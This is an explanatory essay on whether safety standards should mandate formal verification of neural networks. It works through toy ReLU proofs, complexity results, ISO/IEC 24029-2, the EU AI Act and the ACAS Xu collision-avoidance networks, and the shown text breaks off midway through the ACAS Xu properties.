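# Should standards require formal verification of neural networks?

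## What a proof about a neural network says and how a standard can ask for one

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network, as modelled, satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. The proof therefore covers inputs that testing could miss, since testing checks the network's answers on only some inputs.

Technical standards set out what a manufacturer must do or show before regulators and buyers accept a product. Supporters of requiring proofs about neural networks argue that a requirement would force manufacturers to write precise specifications and would bring in money for better tools. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, compare machine learning with older safety-critical software, for which standards bodies built up binding rules over many years, and they expect mandatory guarantees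 to make machine-learning systems safer too. Opponents answer that the provable properties are narrow, that buyers will read "formally verified" as "safe", and that the work will draw money and attention away from testing and from the engineering of the whole system. In *Verification of the learned model*, University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that the property researchers prove most often would support any safety claim.

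### Properties and verifiers

In neural network verification, a property is a precise statement with two parts, a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. It holds if every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. The inputs that meet the first condition make up the input domain. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives a typical example, in which the input condition describes a vehicle close to an obstacle and the output condition excludes the action that would make it collide.

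A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. It can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the domain for which the property fails), or no answer, because time ran out or its approximations were too coarse. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. A user needs soundness to trust a reported proof and completeness to expect one when the property holds. Neither is much use alone; for example, a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

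Many of the properties people care about most are hard to state mathematically. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier for animals. Nobody knows how to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. But one can state mathematically that the answer should not change when the picture changes slightly, a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of x₀. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. A proof of local robustness at that image, for a set of changes that includes single pixels, would rule out that error.

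If the definition requires only that the network's answer stay the same under every small change to the image, a network that mistakes a dog for a cat under all of those changes satisfies it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang include the correct label in their definition, which solves the problem only for images that somebody has already labelled.

### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with one input x, three neurons and one output y:

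y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) + ReLU(x−2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a very common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let the input domain be all x from 0 to 2 and the property be y ≤ 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. On this domain ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, ReLU(x−1) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x−2) is always 0. Adding up the extremes puts y between −1 and 2. The upper bound is above 1.5, so it doesn't show whether y can exceed that limit. The values of y actually range from 0 to 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the neurons as independent. It combines the highest value of the first neuron, which occurs at x = 2, with the lowest value of the second, which occurs only when x ≤ 1.

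We can split the domain at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. From 0 to 1, only the first neuron is active and y = x, which is at most 1. From 1 to 2, y = x − (x−1) = 1. These two cases cover the whole domain, so y never exceeds 1, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

If the property had been y ≤ 0.9, the same calculation would have produced the counterexample x = 1, where y = 1. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once.

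For x = 3, the network outputs 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which is above 1.5. The proof is still correct, because it applies only to inputs in its domain, and 3 is outside that domain.

The same toy network illustrates local robustness. Suppose a device sounds an alarm whenever y is above 0.5. At x = 0.8 the alarm sounds, and it keeps sounding until x drops to 0.5. The decision at 0.8 is therefore locally robust for every ε below 0.3, but not for ε = 0.3.

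### How tools do this for larger networks

Real verifiers generalise the two moves in the example, bounding and splitting.

Bounding belongs to a family of methods called abstract interpretation. The tool replaces the set of values a layer can take with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box, and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer. The method is sound because if the final shape satisfies the output condition, so does everything inside it. It is incomplete because the shape also contains values the network never produces. In the example, suppose we cut the stretch from 1 to 2 into equal pieces and use interval bounds on each. A piece of width w gives the bound y ≤ 1 + w. Two pieces are enough to prove y ≤ 1.5 and a hundred are enough to prove y ≤ 1.01, but no number of pieces is enough to prove y ≤ 1, although it is true.

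Better shapes can give much tighter bounds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a version that bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and lets the tool choose any slope α from 0 to 1 for the lower line. In the example, only the second neuron is undecided, and the lower line gives y ≤ x − α(x−1). The bound over the whole domain is 2 with α = 0, 1.5 with α = 0.5, and exactly 1 with α = 1, without any splitting. Every α in this range gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for the tightest one. Tight bounds are harder to get for deep networks, because the slack from one layer feeds into the next.

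Solver methods work by splitting a problem into cases. The tool encodes the network, the input condition and the *negation* of the output condition as one set of constraints, then checks whether any values satisfy all of them. Any values that do are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once the tool has fixed the state of every one, the remaining problem is linear and standard algorithms solve it quickly. But a network with n ReLUs can force a naive solver through 2ⁿ cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. The toy network has eight combinations, but only two need checking because, on its domain, the first neuron is always on and the third always off. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues designed their solver to split only when it has no other way forward, and on aircraft collision-avoidance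 networks of that size, the depth of nested splits stayed well below 300.

### Why exact verification is hard

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a short construction that shows why clever engineering has a limit here. It starts with any set of points, some pairs of which are connected by lines. Each point i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the lines. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, ReLU(xᵢ−xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ−xᵢ), so one hidden layer is enough.

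The sum is convex in each input, so we can always move an xᵢ to at least one end of its range, 0 or 1, without lowering the output. The output therefore reaches its maximum at some input where every point is at 0 or 1, and there it equals the number of lines between the 0 group and the 1 group. Proving "output ≤ k" is then the same as proving that no division of the points into two groups has more than k lines crossing it. For a triangle, the maximum is 2. For arbitrary drawings, finding the maximum is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

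Katz and colleagues gave the original argument for ReLU networks, using logical formulas in place of drawings. They turned each clause "a or b or c" into the expression 1 − ReLU(1−a−b−c), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 otherwise, and then asked whether all these expressions could equal 1 at once. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of that proof. They also strengthened the result by showing that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. However, they found that exact verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

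Strictly, searching for a counterexample is the NP-complete problem. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes as coNP-complete and identifies as the task of complete verifiers. The difference matters to an auditor because one run of the network is enough to check a counterexample, while a proof that none exists may be enormous.

Verification remains hard in general even if the network is narrow, the answer can be approximate, or the weights are randomly perturbed. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that proving a bound stays coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Soltanalian's main theorem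 shows that, under a standard assumption, random noise in the weights does not yield a method that is fast for every starting network, although noise might be expected to break up the contrived cases.

All of these are worst-case results, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Still, nobody can promise that a tool will settle a given property of a given network by a given date, so a clause that demands a proof has to provide for the answer "unknown". Such a clause also gives manufacturers a reason to choose networks and properties that the tools can handle, which could be good or bad depending on whether the easy properties are the ones that matter.

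### From a proof to a safe product

A proof supports a conclusion about safety only if several other things are true, and none of them follows from the proof.

The property must capture what matters, and this is where Khlaaf and Ryan are most sceptical. They argue that the neighbourhoods in robustness proofs are arbitrary, and that nobody can list all the future inputs around which the answer should stay constant, so it is unclear what a set of proofs about individual points would establish. They are less critical of properties that describe what the network should *do*, provided the system has a clear specification. In their view, cameras and other perception systems have no specification that lends itself to proof.

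This is probably the central disagreement about the value of requiring verification. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people who verify ordinary software, found that well-defined requirements are a key factor in whether verification is applicable, and that finding errors is the most important sign of its success apart from the guarantee itself. That fits the supporters' case when a specification can be written, because the manufacturer has to write it down and trying to prove that the network meets it exposes mistakes. When no one can write the specification, requiring verification won't change that, and the manufacturer will prove something easier.

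The input domain in the proof must match actual use. The toy network's output stayed within its limit for x from 0 to 2 but not at x = 3, and a proof that covers only 0 to 2 gives no indication of that failure. Someone has to show that the product's inputs stay inside the domain, either by analyzing its operating environment or by including a check that rejects out-of-range inputs.

The verified model must match the deployed program. Engineers typically train a network in one software framework, export it to a file and give that file to the verifier, while the product runs yet another version. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways these versions can differ: the export may miss part of the program's control flow, the convention for padding the edges of an image may change, the software may prepare the data differently, or the arithmetic may round where the proof assumed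 exact numbers. The proof may then be valid for the network that was verified but not apply to the one in use.

Both the verifier's algorithm and its code must be sound, and programs have bugs. Katz and colleagues said one of the next steps for their tool was to produce proofs that an outside checker could confirm.

Finally, the rest of the system must work correctly. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug-finding tool over the code of YOLO, a widely used object-recognition program. Among other faults, it flagged memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. A proof about the intended weights would not catch that. Dolcetti and colleagues, who favour mandatory guarantees, also complain that few verification methods in their field cover the whole pipeline. Their further claim that a system is safe only if all its components and interactions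 are safe seems too strong, because engineers regularly build safe systems out of fallible parts by adding a fallback. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the one-pixel traffic-light error potentially unsafe *if* there is no fallback measure. Where a good fallback exists, spending money on it may improve safety more than spending it on a proof about the classifier.

Engineers usually collect evidence on all these points in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A proof can be a strong part of a safety case but cannot replace it.

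### The forms a clause can take

"Standards should require verification" could mean several different things. The wordings in the table are invented, to make the contrast plain.

| Form | Example wording | A manufacturer without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | "The manufacturer shall prove property P for every input in domain D." | Cannot claim conformity |
| Graded recommendation | "Formal verification is recommended at risk level 3 and highly recommended at level 4." | Can conform, but may have to justify the omission at the higher levels |
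| Conditional requirement | "Anyone who claims formal verification shall state the property, the domain, the model and the verifier." | Can conform, and must not make the claim |
| Permission | "The manufacturer may use formal verification." | Can conform |

A mandate makes formal verification a condition of conformity. Its effect depends largely on whether it also specifies the property and the domain. If it leaves them to the manufacturer, compliance can take almost no effort. The maker of the toy network could prove y ≤ 100, or could shrink the domain until the proof succeeded. If the mandate specifies them, the committee that drafts the standard has to do the hardest part of the work for every kind of product the standard covers.

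Older safety standards already use graded recommendations. In a final draft on verifying and validating AI systems, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) list IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, EN 50128 for railway software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles among the standards that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. The draft's own wording is permissive, in that an organization "can apply" formal methods, simulation or evaluation, in any combination. Grading by risk also matches what practitioners report. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, 22 of 29 interviewees named the criticality of the software as a key criterion for deciding when verification is useful. A graded recommendation is weaker than a mandate, because a manufacturer with a reasonable justification can decline to follow it.

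A conditional requirement leaves formal verification optional but sets rules for anyone who uses or advertises it. It is meant to address the opponents' worry about buyers by making sellers state the limits of the proof next to the claim. It does little for the supporters' hope that mandatory verification will fund better tools.

### False assurance and how to detect it

This worry is called false assurance, which means having more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports. It can arise without anyone lying. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, repeats Chan and colleagues' observation that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than its premises support. "Formally verified" may well be such a claim. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who work on these proofs, mention people's natural tendency to overtrust automation.

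The best direct evidence on whether this happens comes from another kind of product. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, added a green "formal verification" icon to certain features of a password manager and interviewed ten people who tried it. When asked what the icon meant, five mentioned formal verification, and the other five gave a general answer about security, such as that the passwords were safe. Six correctly identified the password generator and the storage as the verified features. Three thought the whole product was verified, one of them because the icon appeared in several places.

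The opponents predict this mistake, but the study had only ten participants, recruited through the researchers' own network. The researchers also concede that their explanation may have led participants to confuse verification with security.

Their follow-up survey of 200 people is larger but less informative on this point. In it, 86.5 per cent agreed that being "mathematically correct" would make them more willing to use a password manager, and over half of those who valued it gave security as a reason. But 76.5 per cent were also swayed by certification from a "Password Manager Security Group" that the researchers had invented, and most of the differences between the factors were not statistically significant. Respondents were also told that the product's features were "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", so anyone who concluded that the whole product was proven was not misreading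 the survey. The survey measured willingness to use a product, which is different from overconfidence in it, and its respondents were members of the public, who may respond to proofs differently from safety engineers buying a component.

Better evidence would come from comparing what people believe with what the proof supports. One could give engineers or purchasing officers the same technical file, with and without the words "formally verified", and ask them how likely particular failures are. The label gives false assurance if it lowers their estimates for failures that the proof does not cover. One could also search project records for tests that a team dropped because of a proof, and check whether the proof covered the faults those tests would have caught.

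When a product announced as verified fails, the failure may show only that the proof had limits, which everyone involved may have known. It becomes evidence of false assurance once marketing, a purchasing decision or a cancelled test shows that somebody relied on the proof for the thing that failed.

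## ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the European AI standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification, to prove that a neural network is robust. It is written for developers who already have to assess a network's robustness, and it does not require anyone to produce a proof. Any requirement to assess a product's robustness comes from a regulator, a customer or another standard.

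ISO/IEC also give formal methods a supporting role. They say that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis, so formal methods can complement the others. The developer builds a formal model that captures every possible behaviour of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A developer can therefore follow the methodology fully without obtaining a proof, for example if the tool runs out of time.

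### Four kinds of robustness property

ISO/IEC describe stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, and note that the list is not exhaustive.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. Local robustness is one example. A developer can ask about stability in a closed form ("is the variation under this threshold?") or an open one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For the alarm on the toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) + ReLU(x−2), a closed question is whether it keeps sounding when x varies by up to 0.2 from 0.8. An open question is what the largest domain is on which it keeps sounding, and the answer is every x above 0.5.

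A manufacturer can fail a closed question but not an open one, which only produces a measurement. A standard could therefore take a middle course between mandating formal verification and merely permitting it, by requiring manufacturers to report the largest domain on which they could prove stability. The committee would get precise specifications and comparable figures without having to choose a threshold for every product, but a manufacturer could report a tiny domain and still conform.

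Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. The toy network is sensitive to x between 0 and 1, where its output rises from 0 to 1, but not between 1 and 2, where its output stays flat. In the draft standard, ISO/IEC (2022) explained sensitivity as responding to informative changes. The published note has this backwards, describing a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. This is presumably an editing slip, but it is in the definitions, and the standard's main benefit is supposed to be precision.

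Relevance ranks the inputs by how much each affects the output. In a network that reads medical scans, for example, the tissue should matter more than the hospital's label in the corner of the image. Reachability is whether an AI agent can get into a certain set of states in a given environment, for example whether a drone's controller could ever fly it into a building. A proof about reachability therefore needs a model of the environment as well as of the network. This makes it more relevant to the safety of the whole product than proofs of the other properties, but the model of the environment could also be wrong.

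The choice of property also determines whether anyone needs a proof. ISO/IEC give the introductory example of an image that a network labels "car" and ask whether changing any one pixel could change the label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each of which could change to about 16.8 million other colours. That makes around 17 billion altered images, and a determined developer could run the network on all of them. If instead every colour value in the image may move up or down by one level, there can be more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ altered images, and only a proof can cover them all.

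Both examples are local properties. ISO/IEC 24029-2 illustrates the type with a correctly classified image of a car, which must still be classified as a car under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. The standard acknowledges, as its 2022 draft did, that such a guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. Global properties avoid this problem because they hold for all possible inputs, but developers find them harder to specify unless each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision avoidance systems but not in images, where the inputs are single pixels. The standard treats the narrow scope of local guarantees as a drawback of a useful method, which is a milder view than Khlaaf and Ryan's.

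### Requirements and advice

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The table sorts the clauses on domain, stability and sensitivity by which of these words they use.

| Subject | Requirement | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Clearly defined attributes determine it | It suffices for the intended task; training data represent the data expected in use; the attributes have bounds |
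| Proving performance under noise | The developer states a stability property | Use the property where the expected behaviour has some regularity, not on chaotic systems |
| Stability criterion | It defines the inputs, the outputs and the expected property | Use one for any decision a network makes, such as a classification |
| Comparing networks by stability | Same task, same domain, same objective | None |
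| Sensitivity analysis to show that a network stays bounded | It covers a domain | Better suited to domains with some regularity |

These requirements apply only to developers who choose to do the work. A developer who wants to prove that a network copes with noise has to state a stability property, and one who wants to compare two networks has to use the same domain for both. The most useful requirement is probably that the stability criterion, the rule for deciding whether a stability property holds, "shall define at least the domain value space and output value space" behind the result, along with the property. This wording is the same in the draft and the published standard.

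This comes close to a conditional requirement, but it leaves out some of a proof's limits. The clause does not require developers to name the verifier or the version of the network, so a developer could satisfy it even if the deployed program differed from the verified one in the ways that George and colleagues list. It also applies to the technical assessment and not to the brochure, which may be the only document a buyer sees.

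The advice to use a stability criterion for every decision-making network comes close to recommending formal verification for all of them. ISO/IEC defines a stability criterion as one that establishes whether a property holds throughout a domain, not just on a set of examples. Ordinary testing cannot establish that unless the domain is small enough to test every input. But the advice does not vary with risk. It applies equally to a program that sorts holiday photographs and to one that looks for tumours, and most manufacturers would have good reason to ignore it, at least for the photograph sorter.

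The published version has stricter rules for doing a proof than the draft. The conditions for comparing networks, which the draft said "need to" hold, became requirements, as did a clear definition of the domain. But the clause on sensitivity analysis became less strict. A strict auditor could have read the draft as requiring the analysis, while the published clause applies only when a developer uses it. The draft also said that a stability check shows whether performance "will hold too". The final text correctly weakens this to "can hold too", because a stable network can still be wrong.

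### A wider meaning of "formal methods"

The subcommittee responsible for ISO/IEC 24029-2 is also preparing ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, a technical specification on verifying and validating AI systems. National bodies had until 12 September 2025 to vote on the final draft, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second final draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), and ANSI, the American standards institute, still listed that draft as the most recent version in August. The public listings give the second draft's scope but not its clauses, so the wording may have changed since the 2025 draft.

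In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC place methods on a scale from less assurance and effort to more. Conventional testing is the baseline, and a developer can add run-time monitoring, model checking (an automated search through a system's possible states) and theorem proving. The more thorough methods generally take more expertise. ISO/IEC do not match the methods to classes of product, though they could have used the scale to recommend stronger methods for riskier products.

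Run-time monitoring is an odd item on a list of formal methods. A monitor can catch a bad output when it occurs, but it proves nothing about future inputs. The draft's example uses of formal methods include assessing data quality, tracking where data came from, and checking regulatory compliance. If a standard using this vocabulary required manufacturers to "apply formal methods", one of them could comply by keeping good records of its training data, so a mandate intended to secure proofs would have to require them explicitly.

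The draft has a similar problem with soundness. ISO/IEC first describe it as the ability to identify all valid behaviours of a system correctly, and completeness as the ability to identify all invalid ones. They then add the usual definitions, which don't match. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound in the usual sense but identifies no valid behaviour. The first descriptions look more like the usual definitions with the names swapped. Two laboratories could therefore certify the same tool as "sound" and mean different things.

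The draft is firmer about simulation than about proof. An organization "can" apply formal methods, but ISO/IEC recommend simulation for AI systems that control physical machines, such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots. They recommend it because early trials on public roads are dangerous, rare situations are hard to stage, and a simulator can treat the system as a black box when some of its components are unavailable. This gives some support to opponents of a mandate, since the method the committee recommends most strongly for such machines works on the whole system.

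However, ISO/IEC present proof and testing as complementary in the draft. They note that analysis can suggest additional test cases, and they describe FANNet, a method that uses model checking to measure how much noise a trained network tolerates. When a network fails the check, FANNet's counterexamples help show whether the network is too sensitive to a particular input or has picked up a bias in training. A failed proof can therefore improve the tests, provided the manufacturer still has the budget to run them.

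Graded recommendations may fit better in functional safety, the field of IEC 61508, where engineers already sort systems by the risk a failure would create. ISO and IEC have a separate project on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### Narrowing a property until it passes

For solver methods, ISO/IEC write the check as one formula:

Φ = α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β

Here α is the precondition on the inputs, φ describes the network, and β is the postcondition on the outputs. Values that satisfy Φ are a counterexample. When the solver can neither find a counterexample nor rule one out, the draft advises strengthening the precondition, the postcondition or both, and repeating this until the solver reaches an answer.

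A stronger precondition is harder to meet, so it admits fewer inputs. Suppose the maker of the toy network wants to show that y ≤ 1.5 for every x from 0 to 3. This is false, because beyond x = 2 the output is x − 1, which exceeds 1.5 once x passes 2.5. A solver would find this immediately in a network with three neurons, so this example uses interval bounds to represent a solver that has run out of time on a large network. The bounds put y between −2 and 4, which neither proves nor disproves the claim.

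The maker now strengthens the precondition to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.5. On this domain ReLU(x) is at most 1.5, ReLU(x−1) is at least 0 and ReLU(x−2) is 0, so y is at most 1.5. The tool reports a correct proof, but the proof covers only half of the original domain, and all the failures are in the other half.

Strengthening the postcondition doesn't have this effect. A proof that y ≤ 1 also proves that y ≤ 1.5. The catch is in the counterexamples. If the maker tightens the limit to 0.9 on the domain from 0 to 2, the tool finds x = 1, where y = 1, and this is no failure of the original property. So the meaning of a result depends on what the developer changed to get it:

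| Change to the question | If the tool then finds a proof | If it then finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | The proof covers only the smaller domain | It refutes the original property too |
| Stronger postcondition | It proves the original property too | It may not refute the original property |
| Weaker postcondition | It may not prove the original property | It refutes the original property too |
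| Added facts about the network, all true | It proves the original property | It refutes the original property |

The draft's own example strengthens the postcondition for a classifier. At first, the output for the correct class must lie between 0 and 1, and the draft then adds limits on the outputs for the other classes. This is a good change, but mainly because the first version was too weak to express the requirement. A network that scores a picture of a dog 0.4 for "dog" and 0.9 for "cat" would satisfy the first version and still give the wrong answer. In general, a stronger postcondition makes counterexamples easier to find but does not make proofs easier. The advice may come from the verification of programs with loops, where a stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove because it carries over from one iteration to the next.

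ISO/IEC also suggest giving the solver additional facts, for example that certain ReLUs are always on or always off. This can greatly reduce the solver's work, but a single false assumption can invalidate the proof. In the toy network, the third neuron is always off for x from 0 to 2. If someone extends the domain to 3 but keeps that assumption, the tool computes y = x − (x−1) = 1 for every x from 1 to 3 and concludes that y never exceeds 1.5, although running the network at x = 3 gives 2. The draft mentions that establishing such facts takes further analysis, which an auditor would need to see along with the solver's result.

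A developer can have an honest reason to narrow a domain. If the device rejects every reading above 1.5, the smaller domain is the right one, and the failed attempt on the larger one may have shown the engineers that they needed the check. They would still have to decide what the device does with a reading of 2. However, the result can mislead someone who doesn't know that the domain was narrowed. The stability requirement in ISO/IEC 24029-2 makes a developer state the domain of the final criterion, but not the domain the developer began with.

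A standard could fix this with little extra work by having the manufacturer record the intended domain before verification starts and then report a result for every part of it. For the toy network, the entry would read "proved from 0 to 1.5, undecided from 1.5 to 3, counterexample at x = 3". The rule would matter more under a mandate. An undecided result now has few consequences for a manufacturer, but if conformity depended on a proof, shrinking the domain would often be the easiest way to get one.

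### What a mandate would do in European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. It doesn't mention formal verification. The cybersecurity attacks that providers must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A proof of local robustness could be good evidence on that point. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A standard that required a proof even where a good fallback exists would therefore be narrower than the law it is meant to support.

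The law leaves the detail to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. The draft covering accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) planned to adopt it unchanged, and its listing, *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), gives 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. ISS links the draft to the AI Act but does not mark it as harmonised, which, according to ISS's note, means that the EU's Official Journal had not cited it.

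The listing gives the draft's scope but not its clauses, so it does not show whether the draft mentions formal verification. The scope makes a detailed mandate look unlikely, because it describes high-level "horizontal" requirements, which apply across all kinds of AI system, and a method for fitting them to particular uses. A clause that names a property and an input domain would not suit both a program that ranks job applicants and one that steers a crane. A horizontal standard could require manufacturers to prove *some* suitable property, but they could then choose an easy one. A meaningful mandate would probably have to be in a standard for one type of product.

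ISO/IEC 24029-2 might have become a European standard on proofs. ISO/IEC credit the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI with collaborating on it, and the British Standards Institution (BSI)'s July 2022 draft, *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2* (2022), had "EN" in its number, the mark of a European standard. The published British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2* (2023), has no "EN". Most likely, a European adoption was planned but did not happen alongside the international publication. European manufacturers can still follow ISO/IEC 24029-2, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity unless a European version appears in the Official Journal.

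That presumption is the main legal effect of a harmonised standard. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard remains voluntary. If it required a proof, a manufacturer without one could still sell a high-risk system, but would have to show by other means that the system satisfies Article 15. For some biometric systems, a provider that does not fully apply the harmonised standards must also bring in an outside assessor. Requiring formal verification in a harmonised standard would therefore strongly encourage it without making it compulsory. The pressure would probably be greatest on small manufacturers, which may not have the lawyers and engineers needed to show compliance another way.

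The presumption also increases the risk of false assurance, a point that opponents of a mandate could emphasise more than they usually do. If the standard covered robustness and accepted a set of local proofs as sufficient, a manufacturer could prove stability around a few thousand test images, and the authorities would presume that the system is robust in the sense of Article 15 unless they had evidence to rebut this. A badly drafted harmonised standard would therefore extend a mistake like reading "formally verified" as "safe" from individual buyers to the enforcement of the law.

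The committees have somewhat more time than they expected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Statistical evidence as the alternative

A manufacturer without a proof would most likely turn to statistics. ISO and IEC are preparing a companion to ISO/IEC 24029-2 on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and BSI published the British version of the draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), in February 2026. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's 42119 series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, is an overview of testing. According to its catalogue entry, it is also meant to serve a practical purpose by providing standardised test records for audits, regulatory submissions and safety cases.

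If a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from the conditions in which the product will work, and the network passes on every one, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or require solving an NP-hard problem. But the tester does need to know the right answer for each input, which for images usually means paying people to label them.

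On the toy network this approach does better than the narrowed proof. The property y ≤ 1.5 fails on one sixth of the domain from 0 to 3. Thirty random tests have only a 0.4 per cent chance of all missing that sixth, so they would almost certainly reveal the failures that the proof from 0 to 1.5 left out. But if the failures occupied only a millionth of the domain, 3,000 random tests would miss them 99.7 per cent of the time, while a proof over the whole domain could not miss them.

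Both kinds of evidence depend on a description of how people will use the product. A proof requires the set of possible inputs, and a statistical claim also requires information about how often each one occurs, which is harder to find out. But small mistakes in the description affect the statistical claim less. If 2 per cent of real inputs come from conditions that the tester left out, the failure rate can rise by at most about 2 percentage points. A proof still holds for the other inputs but gives no bound on what the network does with the omitted ones.

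Whether testing or proof is better evidence for Article 15 depends on the source of the errors. For sensor noise, bad weather and ordinary faults, the failure rate usually matters most, and testing can estimate it. The article also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics, which are statistical, in the instructions for use. Adversarial examples are different because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If a harmful input is within the attacker's reach, its rarity in normal use is little protection, so a low measured failure rate is weak evidence of safety against attack. The case for asking for a proof is strongest here, as long as the proof covers the changes an attacker can actually make.

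## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS, the equipment that warns the pilots of large airliners about nearby traffic. About once a second, ACAS Xu takes in the position and speed of its own aircraft (the ownship) and of another aircraft (the intruder) and issues an advisory. The horizontal part of the system has five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no action required), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second). Researchers rebuilt this part with neural networks.

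The ACAS Xu networks seem especially well suited to formal verification. They are small and have only five inputs each. Every input is a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed, so engineers can write down what a network should do in a given situation.

### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft mathematically and computed in advance a table of the best advisory for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues put the horizontal table at over 2 GB and mention concern about fitting it into certified avionics. The latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

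*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian et al., 2018) trained networks to approximate the table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. It used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the table's other five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores every advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB. The table was split among networks to make lookups faster, but this also kept each network small enough for a verifier to handle.

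The table has a finite number of entries, while a network also accepts every value in between. Earlier evaluations ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that these simulations cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks and checked them with Reluplex, their solver. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, where the network must not answer "clear of conflict". The condition on inputs is

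1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the condition on outputs is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship's nose, and ψ is the difference between the two headings. The angles are in radians, so a ψ close to π means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second.

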